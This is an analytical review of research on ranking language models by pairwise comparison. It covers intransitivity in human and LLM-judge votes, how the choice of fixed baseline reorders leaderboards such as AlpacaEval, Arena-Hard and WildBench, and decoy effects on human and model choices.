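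This model fits three annotators ranking hundreds of possible answers to one prompt. It is a poor guide to a leaderboard with thousands of votes on a few dozen systems, where chance matters less and a lasting cycle needs a systematic pattern, such as different systems being good at different kinds of prompt. Such patterns don't have to be especially contrived. When Liu and colleagues simulated random divisions of a population among the six possible rankings of three answers, about 6% of the divisions produced a cycle, though only data can show whether real populations divide that way.

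### A test on Chatbot Arena votes

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, provides the most direct test on human votes about AI answers. The data are 57,477 votes on 64 language models in Chatbot Arena. The test works as follows:

1. Remove ties, which make up 31% of the votes. Keep only pairs of models with at least 100 remaining votes, and then only the largest group of models that these pairs link together. This leaves 32 models, 74 of the 496 possible pairs and 15,001 votes.
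2. Convert each win rate into log odds, the logarithm of wins divided by losses. Under Bradley–Terry, the log odds around any closed loop must add up to zero. In the earlier example where A beats B and B beats C 60% of the time each, those two pairs contribute 0.41 apiece, so C against A must contribute −0.81.
3. Find the scores that come closest to matching all 74 pairs, and measure how much of the variation in log odds they leave unexplained. Xing calls this the cyclic share. It was 4.2%.
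4. Work out how much of that could be luck. With about 200 votes per pair, each win rate is uncertain by up to seven percentage points either way, so some loops will fail to add up even if Bradley–Terry is exactly right. Xing took the fitted Bradley–Terry scores as the truth, simulated new votes with the same number per pair, and repeated this 2,000 times. The average cyclic share was 2.5%, and only 5% of the simulations exceeded 3.5%.

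Fewer than one in a hundred simulations produced a share as large as 4.2% (p = 0.008), so chance is an unlikely explanation.

The name "cyclic share" is a little misleading, because the share can be large even when there is no cycle. In the earlier 55/60/80 example, the log odds around the loop add up to about 1.2 instead of zero, yet every majority agrees with the order A, B, C. The Arena test rules out only scores that predict votes through the Bradley–Terry formula, although Xing describes the result as a rejection of every possible single score. The test also doesn't show that voters preferred A to B, B to C and C to A for any three models.

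The misfit can still put systems in the wrong order. Xing gives an example that amounts to A beating both B and C 60% of the time while B beats C 88% of the time. With equal numbers of votes on each pair, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks B first, although A wins most votes against both B and C.

Xing's explanation is limited attention. A vote can be close to 50–50 because two answers are about equally good, or because one is much better but the difference takes effort to see, as when the other hides a subtle error in fluent prose. If voters notice differences more easily in some pairs than in others, the log odds stop adding up, even if everyone would agree on the order after careful study. The results by prompt category fit this account loosely. The cyclic share was 8.1% on coding prompts, compared with 4.5% expected from noise, and 4.1% on creative prompts, compared with 2.9%. Mathematics prompts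 showed no excess over noise, and the coding result isn't statistically significant on its own (p = 0.088).

Xing does not claim that the votes prove this explanation, because they come from many people and many prompts, and pooling them can produce the same pattern even when every voter is fully attentive. The platform also chose which models to pair, so the result applies to those 74 pairs rather than to all 496. The result held when Xing changed the minimum number of votes per pair to 50 (p = 0.046) or 200 (p = 0.008), but it weakened to p = 0.06 when each tie counted as half a win. I consider the evidence fairly good but not conclusive, since ties are nearly a third of the votes and many evaluations count them that way.

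### A clear winner, and confusion behind it

Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair (2026), in *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback*, examined head-to-head win rates directly in seven sets of human votes on text, image, video, vision and search systems. Four of the seven sets contained a cycle, though all seven had a Condorcet winner. Strong transitivity failed in all seven, so each set has two baselines that would rank the same pair of systems in opposite orders.

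One of those four covers eight image generators from Arena, which the paper labels A to H. Generator A beats every other one between 60% and 74% of the time. Behind it, B beats D 52% of the time, D beats C 52% and C beats B 51%. Each of these three comes out ahead of the other two under some baseline:

| Baseline | B's win rate | C's win rate | D's win rate | Best of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
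| A | 38% | 40% | 37% | C |
| G | 60% | 58% | 62% | D |
| H | 67% | 64% | 65% | B |

A would rank first with any of these eight as the baseline, because none of the others wins more than 67% against any opponent and A does better against every opponent.

Margins this thin may be due to chance. Distinguishing a true 51% from an even split takes about 9,600 votes on that pair, and distinguishing 52% takes about 2,400. Some of the other data sets provide even weaker evidence. For three of the seven, Gharat and colleagues required only one vote per pair, so a few stray votes can easily create a cycle. In the Chatbot Arena set, for instance, GPT-4 beats every other model, and the cycle they report is among three small early models, RWKV-4-Raven-14B, ChatGLM-6B and GPT4All-13B-snoozy.

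Finding a Condorcet winner every time is compatible with Liu and colleagues' proof that one becomes rare as the number of answers grows. Their result concerns a few people ranking many answers with no clear favourite. The Arena sets compare only a handful of systems, such as five for text and eight for images, and one system is often clearly the best.

### The missing experiment

To measure how much individual cycles contribute, researchers would need the same person to judge A against B, B against C and A against C on the same prompt, preferably several times with other comparisons in between, as Tversky did. None of the AI votes described above were collected this way, and public data like this seem scarce. An Arena visitor who has voted on one pair has no reason to return to the same prompt for the other two.

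Data sets in which people rank several answers at once can't show whether a person's pairwise judgments run in circles. A ranking can't contain a cycle, so the pairwise preferences derived from it will look consistent even if the person would have voted in a circle on separate pairs.

Recording how long people take to vote could help with part of the problem. Xing analysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. They took an average of 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest, so response times gave some information about the size of the difference that a single choice did not. People also varied about sixfold in how strongly their choices responded to the same difference. Judging bars is much simpler than judging essays or code, but chatbot voters probably vary at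 least as much.

### How large is the effect?

Xing estimates that, after allowing for noise, the best Bradley–Terry scores lose about 0.0013 bits of information per vote. For two evenly matched systems, that equals the loss from predicting a win rate that is off by about two percentage points, or roughly 15 Elo points.

An error of fifteen Elo points hardly matters when one system beats another 70% of the time, but it is about twice the gap between first and second place on Arena's November text leaderboard. If the misfit is similar for current systems, it is large enough to change the order of neighbouring systems near the top, and collecting more votes on the same pairs would not remove it.

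## How much do rankings move when the fixed baseline is changed?

Researchers have measured the baseline's effect on rankings directly, by changing only the baseline and keeping the systems, prompts and judge the same. They have done this on AlpacaEval, on Arena-Hard and with human votes from Chatbot Arena, and the ranking changed every time. Some of that change is sampling noise, which more prompts would remove, but probably not all of it.

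### Twenty baselines on AlpacaEval

Xu and colleagues took 20 models that appear on both AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena and had GPT-4 Turbo compare every pair on AlpacaEval's prompts. GPT-4 Turbo compared each pair of answers twice in each order, and they averaged the results. They then used each model in turn as the baseline, which produced 20 rankings of the same 20 models.

Only four models (20%) held the same rank in all 20 rankings. On average, 61% of the models held the same rank in any two rankings.

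The changes behind these figures may be small. If 39% of 20 models change rank, about eight models move, which can happen with only four swaps between neighbours. Those swaps would leave the order of 186 of the 190 pairs unchanged. Some of the swaps must also be due to chance. Win rates run from 0% to 100%, so neighbours in a ranking of 20 models are at most about five points apart on average, and a win rate from 805 prompts has a standard error of up to 1.8 points. A few neighbours would probably change places if the baseline stayed the same and only the prompts changed.

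The overall win rates contained no cycles, but they did not fit the Bradley–Terry formula, under which two evenly matched systems have the same win rate against any third. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o split their comparisons evenly, yet against Claude 3 Opus GPT-4o had a win rate of 0.68 and GPT-4 Turbo had 0.72. The two OpenAI models therefore tie when GPT-4o is the baseline, but GPT-4 Turbo leads by four points when Claude 3 Opus is. That lead equals about 33 Elo points, nearly the gap between first and fifteenth place on Arena's November text leaderboard.

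### Cycles on single prompts

The same judge did contradict itself on individual prompts. Xu and colleagues counted how often its three verdicts on three models' answers were intransitive, and repeated the count with an older and weaker judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo:

| Strength of the three models | GPT-4 Turbo as judge | GPT-3.5 Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Clear gaps between all three | 4.0% | 21.4% |
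| One clearly best, the other two close | 6.0% | 22.5% |
| Two close, the third clearly worst | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| All three close | 8.5% | 20.9% |

A judge that tossed a coin for each of the three pairs would produce a cycle 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible sets of verdicts are circular. GPT-3.5 Turbo was therefore only slightly more coherent than random choice, whichever models it compared. GPT-4 Turbo did much better, though its contradictions became more common as the models became more similar.

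A narrow contradiction adds as much to the count as a wide one. If the judge is certain that A beats B and that B beats C, the count is the same whether the judge gives C a 51% or a 100% chance of beating A. Xu and colleagues therefore added a second measure. They used the Bradley–Terry formula to predict each of the three win probabilities from the other two, then averaged the distances between the predictions and the judge's actual probabilities. The average is zero if all three predictions match. GPT-4 Turbo's average ranged from 0.11 for models with clear gaps between them to 0.14 for close models, while GPT-3.5 Turbo's stayed near 0.26.

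Many of the cycles came from position bias, the tendency to favour an answer for its place in the prompt. Xu and colleagues swapped the order of the answers and separated the prompts on which all three verdicts stayed the same from those on which at least one flipped. With GPT-3.5 Turbo as the judge, more than 96% of prompts had a flip. Cycles were far more common on those prompts, but GPT-4 Turbo also produced some on prompts where nothing flipped. Xu and colleagues attribute these to the judge using different criteria for different pairs, as Tversky's students did with gambles.

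For GPT-4 Turbo, averaging the verdicts from both orders of each pair produced 17% to 44% less intransitivity than showing each pair once in a random order. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, averaging slightly increased intransitivity, because the average of two opposite verdicts is close to 50% and gives almost no information about which answer is better. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced position bias but increased the number of cycles.

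With a judge as good as GPT-4 Turbo, the contradictory prompts are a small minority and the others outweigh them, which is probably why the overall win rates had no cycles. A few cycles between whole models did appear when the judge saw each pair only once, in a random order.

### Twenty-two baselines on Arena-Hard

Don-Yehiya and colleagues ran a larger version of this test on Arena-Hard v2.0, which has 500 difficult technical prompts and 250 creative writing prompts. Five open-weight models judged every pair of 22 systems, and each system served in turn as the baseline. The researchers compared each resulting ranking with the same judge's full round-robin ranking and with Chatbot Arena's human ranking from September 2025.

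They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings have a tau of 1, and unrelated rankings have a tau of about 0. These are some of the results with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge:

| Baseline | Agreement with the full round robin | Agreement with the human ranking |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | .818 | .324 |
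| Llama 4 Maverick | .827 | .448 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | .870 | .381 |
| Qwen3 32B | .905 | .581 |
| o3 Mini | .948 | .486 |
| Gemma 3 27B | .957 | .514 |

Every baseline came fairly close to the round robin. Of the 231 pairs of systems, Gemma 3 27B as the baseline put 5 in the wrong order and o3 put 21. The range was wider for agreement with people, from .324 with o3 to .581 with Qwen3 32B, which means putting about 66% or 79% of pairs in the same order as human voters. (A summary elsewhere in the paper gives a narrower range for this judge, .371 to .562.)

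The strongest and weakest systems made the worst baselines. OpenAI's o3 ranked first in the round robin, and Llama 4 Maverick ranked near the bottom. The baselines that best reproduced the round-robin ranking came from the middle of it.

Changing the baseline mattered about as much as changing the judge. With full round robins, agreement with human voters ranged from .333 for the smallest judge, Qwen3 8B, to .514 for GPT-OSS 120B, a spread of .181. According to the paper's summary, the spread between the best and worst baseline under a single judge ranged from .181 to .305. Developers usually put far more effort into choosing the judge than into choosing the baseline.

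o3 was the worst baseline under all five judges and on both measures, so its bad result is not due to chance. The top of the list is less trustworthy, because the baseline that agreed best with people changed with the judge. It was Qwen3 32B under DeepSeek-V3, Gemma 3 27B under GPT-OSS 120B and QwQ 32B under Qwen3 235B. Under DeepSeek-V3, six single baselines agreed with people better than the full round robin (.495), although the round robin used eleven times as many comparisons. That is probably mostly luck, so Qwen3 32B's .581 is not a good reason to pick it as a baseline.

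A smaller test on AlpacaEval, with 11 models, showed the same general pattern. Agreement with the round robin was .964 when either of two mid-ranked models was the baseline, and .600 when the baseline was Falcon 40B, an early, weak model. A preview version of GPT-4 Turbo, the model behind AlpacaEval's own baseline, gave the second-lowest agreement, .782.

### Why extreme baselines separate systems badly

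Suppose system A is 400 Elo points stronger than the baseline and system B is another 70 points stronger. A wins 91% of its comparisons with the baseline and B wins 94%. If the baseline were as strong as A, A would win 50% and B 60%. The weaker baseline shrinks B's lead over A from ten percentage points to three, an effect called saturation. Random error is also smaller near 100%, which partly offsets the smaller lead. But if the Bradley–Terry formula holds, detecting the lead still takes about three and a half times as many prompts with the weaker baseline as with the stronger one.

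On AlpacaEval's first leaderboard, which used text-davinci-003 as the baseline, Claude's win rate was 88.4% and ChatGPT's was 86.1%. The documentation gives standard errors of 1.1 and 1.2 points, so chance could easily explain the gap. Taken at face value, these win rates imply that Claude would beat ChatGPT in 55% of direct comparisons.

An overly strong baseline also makes it harder to tell systems apart. On about 500 of the 750 Arena-Hard prompts, o3's answer beat every other system's. With o3 as the baseline, those prompts can separate two other systems only by how badly each one loses.

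Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a prompt informative for two systems if the judge gives them different verdicts against the baseline. With plain wins and losses, even an ideal baseline leaves about half of the comparisons uninformative. If half the systems beat it on a prompt and half lose, two randomly chosen systems have about an even chance of getting the same verdict, and any other split makes that more likely. Arena-Hard's five-point scale helps somewhat. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the share of informative prompts ranged from 45% with o3 as the baseline to 61% with o3 Mini, and baselines with a higher share generally produced rankings that agreed better with the round robin.

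The researchers then calculated how many prompts a benchmark needs. If the better of two systems gets the better verdict on 55% of the informative prompts, an evaluator needs 617 informative prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. With o3 as the baseline, about 45% of prompts are informative, so the evaluator needs about 1,372 prompts in total, and Arena-Hard v2.0 has 750. Even with o3 Mini, the evaluator would need 1,012. A statistical test that also uses the size of each win lowers the requirement to 930 for a typical baseline, which is still more than the benchmark has. The benchmark is big enough to detect larger differences. If the better system gets the better verdict on 60% of informative prompts, 341 prompts are enough even with o3.

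If the Bradley–Terry formula holds, all baselines give the same order, so saturation by itself only adds noise, which enough prompts would remove. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested sets of 50 to 750 prompts. At around 600 prompts, the average single-baseline ranking caught up with the round-robin ranking in how well it agreed with people, but the ranking with o3 as the baseline remained far behind. This experiment can't show whether the o3 ranking would catch up with several thousand prompts or would reverse some pairs however many prompts were used.

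### Human votes against a single baseline

The choice of baseline also matters when people do the judging. In *The Progress Illusion*, Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025) used the public set of Chatbot Arena votes on 64 models that Xing later tested for cycles. For each of the ten models with the most votes, they ranked the other models by their win rate against it and compared that ranking with Arena's usual Bradley–Terry ranking.

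| Baseline | Votes involving it | Agreement with the usual ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Instant 1 | 4,136 | .583 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 6,165 | .575 |
| Vicuna 33B | 3,720 | .547 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 4,122 | .538 |
| Claude 1 | 3,978 | .517 |
| Vicuna 13B | 3,448 | .501 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 3,545 | .497 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7,083 | .470 |
| Claude 2.1 | 5,583 | .433 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | 7,387 | .399 |

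The baseline with the lowest agreement, GPT-4 Turbo, is the one AlpacaEval uses.

All ten values are low, and much of that must be due to noise. Even GPT-4 Turbo's 7,387 votes average fewer than 120 per opponent across the other 63 models, which leaves a standard error of more than four percentage points on each win rate. The paper doesn't compare these rankings with Bradley–Terry rankings based on equally small random samples of votes, which would be needed to show how much of the disagreement comes from using a single baseline.

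But GPT-4 Turbo came last despite having the most votes, so saturation is a better explanation than a shortage of votes. When Xu, Gaur and colleagues divided the 64 models into four groups by strength, GPT-4 Turbo was the worst of the ten baselines at ordering the weaker groups and the best at ordering the top one. AlpacaEval's choice of GPT-4 Turbo therefore looks poor for ranking everything from Vicuna upwards, but quite reasonable for ranking the models competing with it at the time.

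The same researchers also tried 20 different baselines on AlpacaEval, with its usual machine judge and 46 test models. Agreement with Arena ranged from .673 for ChatGLM2-6B, the weakest of the 20, to .795 for Yi-34B-Chat, from the second-strongest group. The spread was much smaller than with the human votes, partly because every baseline had all 805 prompts. These results only loosely fit Don-Yehiya and colleagues' preference for baselines from the middle. Within each group of test models, the weakest baselines produced the smallest ranking errors, and Xu, Gaur and colleagues concluded that there was no clear rule for choosing a baseline.

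### A reversal on WildBench

Scores from WildBench, another automated benchmark, show two well-known models changing places. WildBench has 1,024 prompts and compares every system with three baselines. A positive score means that the judge preferred the system's answers on balance, and a negative score means that it preferred the baseline's. *The Progress Illusion* lists the following scores for Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Meta's Llama 3 70B:

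| Baseline | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Llama 3 70B | Who leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | −11.28 | −18.43 | Gemini by 7.15 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 27.15 | 30.06 | Llama by 2.91 |
| Llama 2 70B | 40.09 | 45.80 | Llama by 5.71 |
| Average of the three | 18.65 | 19.14 | Llama by 0.49 |

Gemini ranks higher in the first row and Meta's model in the third. Arena's voters preferred Gemini, by 1,227 points to 1,206, which corresponds to winning about 53% of direct comparisons.

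The change from a 7.15-point lead to a 5.71-point deficit is probably not due to chance. Scores run from −100 to 100. If every verdict were as extreme as the scale allows, each score would have a standard error of about three points, and the change between the two leads would have one of about six. The 12.9-point change is about twice that. Real verdicts are milder, so the true standard error is smaller and chance is an even less likely explanation.

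However, changing the baseline from GPT-4 Turbo to Llama 2 70B reverses the order of only 10 of the 210 pairs in a table of 21 models. The Gemini and Llama reversal is the most striking of these. It is probably real, but the largest reversal among 210 pairs will look impressive partly through luck. In each of the other nine, the gap is under three points with at least one of the two baselines, which is well within the range of chance.

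Llama 3 70B's stronger showing against Llama 2 70B doesn't seem to come just from a model beating its own predecessor more reliably than it beats other models. Llama 3 70B also did better than Gemini against Claude 3 Haiku, which isn't a relative. And the smaller Llama 3 8B moved in the opposite direction, from level with Mistral Large when the baseline was GPT-4 Turbo to four points behind when the baseline was Llama 2 70B.

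### Does an inconsistent judge still rank systems well?

*Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) calls intransitivity a central challenge in ranking language models by pairwise comparison. Other work from 2026 suggests the problem is smaller, or at least different.

Estimates of how often machine judges produce cycles (preferring A to B, B to C and C to A) vary a lot. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) tested judges on long answers to questions and found cycles in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 Scout and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These rates exclude sets of three answers in which the first two verdicts already ruled out a cycle, so they overstate the share of all sets that contain one. *Back to Blackwell* (2026) reports that cycles become frequent when a judge compares many answers to the same prompt. It also notes that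 a cycle may involve only the weaker answers and leave a clear winner, as happened with the image generators on Arena.

Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, separated cycles from position bias more carefully. Four models summarised 200 Guardian science articles at a controlled length, and four judges compared the summaries in both orders. When the judges had to pick a winner, swapping the order of the summaries reversed between 24% and 53% of the results, depending on the judge and the layout of the prompt. The judges mostly favoured the summary next to the article, which was the first summary when the article came before them and the second when it came after.

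The researchers then kept only the sets of three summaries for which all three verdicts stayed the same after the swap. Among these, at most 1.7% were circular, and four of the eight combinations of judge and layout had no cycles. So when the order of the answers doesn't decide the verdict, these judges are almost perfectly transitive. But in the worst cases the filter kept only 117 to 161 of 800 sets, and it probably removed many of the close contests in which cycles are most likely.

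Letting the judges declare ties and making them assess each criterion separately reduced order disagreements by 44% to 65%. Xu, Ruis and colleagues had found that allowing ties increased both position bias and cycles, so its effect seems to depend on the judge and the rest of the instructions.

According to *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026), these inconsistencies do very little damage to a ranking if they occur between items of similar quality. Under Bradley–Terry, reversing a verdict on a pair changes the log-likelihood, the measure of fit that determines the scores, by exactly the difference between the two items' scores. A wrong verdict on a nearly even pair therefore barely changes the log-likelihood, while a wrong verdict on a pair with very different scores is strong evidence that the judge has misunderstood something. Counts of flips and cycles give every pair equal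 weight, so mistakes on nearly even pairs dominate them.

Six judges compared texts within two collections of 200 each, school reading passages and student essays, for which human rankings already existed. On the reading passages, Gemma 3 4B chose the same text when the order of the pair was swapped only 22% of the time, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4 nano. Yet their rankings correlated about equally well with the human one, at .68 for Gemma and .69 for GPT-5.4 nano. The judges produced essentially no full cycles. In most of their intransitive results, A tied with B and B tied with C, but A beat C, which can be sensible if two small differences add up to a noticeable one.

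Across the 12 combinations of judge and collection, the accuracy of the judge's ranking correlated at .90 with consistency on pairs that people ranked far apart. It correlated at .56 with consistency on all pairs and at −.61 with the rate of intransitivity. Neither of these last two correlations was statistically significant, but with only 12 data points a moderate effect could easily go undetected.

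This is good news for someone sorting essays of widely varying quality. It is less reassuring for someone ranking systems on a leaderboard, where the top systems are nearly equal and readers care about the close pairs. Brocai and Becker say that close pairs will matter more in that setting. A leaderboard averages over hundreds of prompts, which removes random flips but not a judge's consistent tendency to detect some kinds of difference more readily than others. That tendency can still make two baselines produce different rankings.

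A judge with few cycles may also fail to give the same ranking twice. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) explains this with two extreme cases. A judge that picks a random order on each run and sticks to it has no cycles, but its ranking changes every time. Another judge could give the same circular verdicts on every run, and a fixed method of turning them into a ranking would always return the same one. In the paper's tests, three models prioritised people for homelessness services and emergency care. Llama had the fewest cycles, but Qwen's rankings were the most stable from run to run, so an evaluator who reported only the cycle rate would have picked the less stable of the two.

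### Which baselines do the benchmarks use now?

AlpacaEval 2.0 still uses GPT-4 Turbo as both baseline and default judge. Its official leaderboard last changed in December 2024 and so includes no models from 2025 or 2026, according to *What is AlpacaEval?*, a reference page by the software vendor Klu. Developers can still run the test on their own systems, and the evaluation toolkit EvalScope offers it with the same baseline and judge. EvalScope also offers the first version of Arena-Hard, whose baseline is GPT-4-0314, a model from March 2023.

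Arena-Hard v2.0 uses newer opponents. NeMo Skills, NVIDIA's evaluation toolkit, configures it with o3-mini, and Wizwand's *Chatbot Evaluation on ArenaHard v2*, which collects published results, lists o3-mini at exactly 50, the score a baseline gets against itself. This was a good choice for the systems of 2025, since o3-mini had the highest share of informative prompts of all 22 baselines in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' test. But o3-mini came out in January 2025, and the strongest systems of late 2026 probably beat it on most prompts. Their scores will then cluster near 100%, as GPT-4's did against text-davinci-003.

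## Can adding a third system change which of two others is ahead?

Adding system C to an evaluation can change the order of A and B in two ways. Judges may see A and B differently once they can also compare them with C. Or they may judge A against B exactly as before, but the order changes because the ranking now also counts how A and B did against C. Psychologists have studied the first effect since 1982 and still disagree about how often it happens. The second results from how the ranking is calculated, so careful judging can't prevent it.

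In both cases the evaluation violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that the order of two options should not depend on which other options are present. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed a stricter version in 1959. Under his version, if people choose A twice as often as B when those are the only options, that ratio must stay the same when C is also available.

### The decoy effect

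Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, asked 153 business students to choose between cars, beers, restaurants, lotteries, film and television sets, each described by two numbers. One of their examples uses six-packs of beer:

| Beer | Price | Quality rating (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Target | $1.80 | 50 |
| Competitor | $2.60 | 70 |
| Decoy | $1.80 | 40 |

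The target is cheaper and the competitor is better, so a reasonable person could choose either. The decoy costs as much as the target and is worse, so nobody who notices the target should buy it, but it is still cheaper than the competitor. Huber and colleagues call such an option asymmetrically dominated because the target is at least as good in every respect and the competitor is not.

Most theories of choice at the time assumed that adding an option can't raise the share of an existing one, a condition called regularity. Adding a decoy raised the target's share by about nine percentage points on average, even though students picked the decoy only about 2% of the time. One car's share rose from 44% to 66%. Individual results were erratic, since fewer than 45 students saw each version with a decoy. One beer's share rose from 43% to 63% with one decoy and fell to 35% with another. When 93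 of the students chose again two weeks later without decoys, the difference was only three points, perhaps because many repeated their earlier choices.

The decoy may make the 20-point quality gap seem less serious by widening the range of quality from 50–70 to 40–70, so the target is no longer the worst beer on offer. If so, a decoy rated 30 should work better than one rated 40. But across the six products, the more and less extreme decoys each raised the target's share by 13 points.

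### Attempts to repeat it

In 2014 two groups of researchers reported that the effect largely disappears when people can see or taste what they are choosing. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, offered 507 people a choice between a safe gamble and a risky one, with or without a decoy slightly worse than the risky one. When the chance of winning was written as a percentage, the decoy raised the risky gamble's share from 14% to 28%. When the chance was shown as the shaded part of a wheel, the share rose only from 24% to 26%.

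The effect appeared in four of their five tests with purely numerical descriptions, but in none of the 27 tests in which people could directly perceive at least one of the relevant qualities. A decoy sometimes seemed to hurt the option it resembled. When people tasted cherry and grape Kool-Aid, the grape's share fell from 53% to 39% if a watered-down grape was included, though the drop fell just short of statistical significance. Yang and Lynn (2014), in *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*, got a reliable effect in only 11 of 91 attempts and found that pictures and meaningful verbal descriptions substantially reduced it.

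The original authors replied in the same journal. They accepted that the effect has limits, but argued that many of the failed tests did not meet the conditions it needs. For instance, people have to notice that the target is better than the decoy, and they can't already have a strong preference between the two main options. In 2021, Trendl and colleagues tried to meet those conditions using films, and measured an effect of zero.

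Other evidence gives the decoy effect more support. A meta-analysis, *Where are the context effects?*, covers 23 papers with 29,538 observations and finds that decoys and two related kinds of added option robustly change how choices divide between the original two. *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making* (Devine, Goulding and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3.6 million wine purchases from a British grocery chain, using pairs of popular wines in which one was cheaper and the other had better ratings. Shoppers leaned towards a wine when it was both cheaper and better rated than the average of the other wines on sale, but only by roughly 1%. The researchers also had to infer what was on the shelf from what other customers bought that day.

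The decoy effect is fairly dependable when people compare two numbers on a card, and small or absent in most other settings. Reading two bedtime stories written by chatbots is much more like tasting two drinks than comparing two prices, so decoys probably have little influence on people who judge AI answers, unless a form asks them to score every answer for accuracy and style first, which would give them numbers to compare.

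### Language models choosing from a list

In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) gave language models versions of the beer question about phones, cars, frying pans and houses. The original GPT-3 chose the target 15 to 17 percentage points less often when a decoy was present. This may mean very little, because a model that picks at random would also choose the target about 17 points less often, going from half the time with two options to a third of the time with three.

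The researchers concluded that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, generally makes such biases stronger, but their decoy results are mixed. Flan-T5, an instruction-tuned model from Google, chose the target 20 points more often with a decoy when the target was the cheaper product, and 18 points less often when it was the more expensive one. Adding a decoy may have made the model choose the cheaper product more often both times, whichever product the decoy resembled.

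*Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (Valkanova and Yordanov, 2024) found a clearer effect when GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 acted as recruiters. In one prompt, a hospital needs a nurse. Candidate A has three years' experience of clinical decision-making and six of patient care, and candidate B has six and three. A third candidate, the decoy, has two and five, which is worse than A on both counts but better than B on patient care. The study tested every order of the candidates because both models strongly favoured certain positions in the list. The decoy made its target (here A) more likely to get the job in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and occupation, and a warning in the prompt about decoys did not remove the effect. An applicant could exploit this by also sending in a fake, slightly worse CV.

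Those models are long out of date. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested twelve models available in June 2026 on choices between investments, each described by its expected return and risk. Adding a third investment that was worse than both others left the models' ranking of the first two relatively stable, but changed how strongly they preferred one to the other. Such a change affects which one a model chooses only when the two are nearly equal. The models had to answer with a single token, without reasoning, so they might do better if allowed to reason. Both of the other investments dominated the third, so it was not a decoy in the sense of the beer experiment. Valkanova and Yordanov had found that options dominated by both others made little difference.

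The largest recent test concerns classification rather than preference. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, made 299,463 calls to Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option on a list. A typical task was to decide which of several banking requests a customer's message contained. Every kind of added option, even an unrelated news topic that received almost no probability, changed the odds between the right answer and its strongest rival. After allowing for random variation between calls, the typical change was enough to turn an even split into one between 55–45 and 63–37. An added option that resembled the rival took probability away from it, which is the opposite of a decoy effect.

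### Where could a decoy act in an AI evaluation?

Chatbot Arena, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard show the judge two answers at a time, so there is no third system's answer on the screen to act as a decoy. (Arena-Hard's judge does write its own solution before giving a verdict, and that might serve as a standard for the other two.)

A judge could still carry over an impression from an earlier pair. Someone who has just read a clumsy answer full of bullet points may like a tidy one more than usual, or may be less tolerant of bullet points in the next answer. This can happen to an annotator who works through hundreds of pairs, but not to a language model that judges each pair in a separate call. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotators may form preferences on the spot when a task is ambiguous or depends on values. It draws on older psychological research in which the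 order of presentation and irrelevant alternatives influenced choices, so it gives a reason to look for the effect in annotation but doesn't measure it.

A decoy has more chances to change how two other answers rank when a judge ranks many answers at once. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) includes a prompt that asks a language model to rank seven AI answers from best to worst. The prompt warns against being influenced by the order in which the answers appear, their length or the assistants' names, but not against letting one answer affect the ranking of two others.

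The nearest published test seems to be *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking* (2024). It compared how models ranked four possible answers to a question with how they ranked the remaining three after one was removed. Removing the correct answer significantly changed the order of the rest, and removing a wrong one had a smaller but still noticeable effect. However, the models were ranking fixed answer options rather than responses from competing AI systems.

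Nobody appears to have published a direct test of this. In such a test, a judge would rank answers A and B alone, then with a slightly damaged copy of A added, and then with a slightly damaged copy of B added instead. If the judge favored each answer more when its damaged copy was present, that would be a decoy effect. The test would be inexpensive to run with a language model as the judge.

### The same reversal without a change of mind

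Huber and colleagues also mention an explanation in which the decoy doesn't change how shoppers see the two main beers. Suppose a shopper compares every pair of beers and buys the one with the most wins. The target always beats the decoy, but the competitor sometimes loses to it because the decoy is cheaper. The decoy therefore gives the target extra wins, even if the shopper is undecided between the target and the competitor.

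A leaderboard that averages win rates over a pool does the same calculation. In the earlier 55/60/80 example, A leads B by 55% to 45% when the pool contains only A and B. When C is added and every pair is compared equally often, B leads A by 62.5% to 57.5%, although the judges' verdicts between A and B have not changed.

In any round robin, B finishes ahead of A when

$$\big[P(B,A) - P(A,B)\big] + \sum_{X}\big[P(B,X) - P(A,X)\big] > 0$$

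where the sum covers every other system $X$ in the pool. In the example, the head-to-head result contributes 45 − 55 = −10 points and C contributes 80 − 60 = +20. The reversal doesn't require a full round robin either. B overtakes A as soon as comparisons with C make up more than a third of each system's total.

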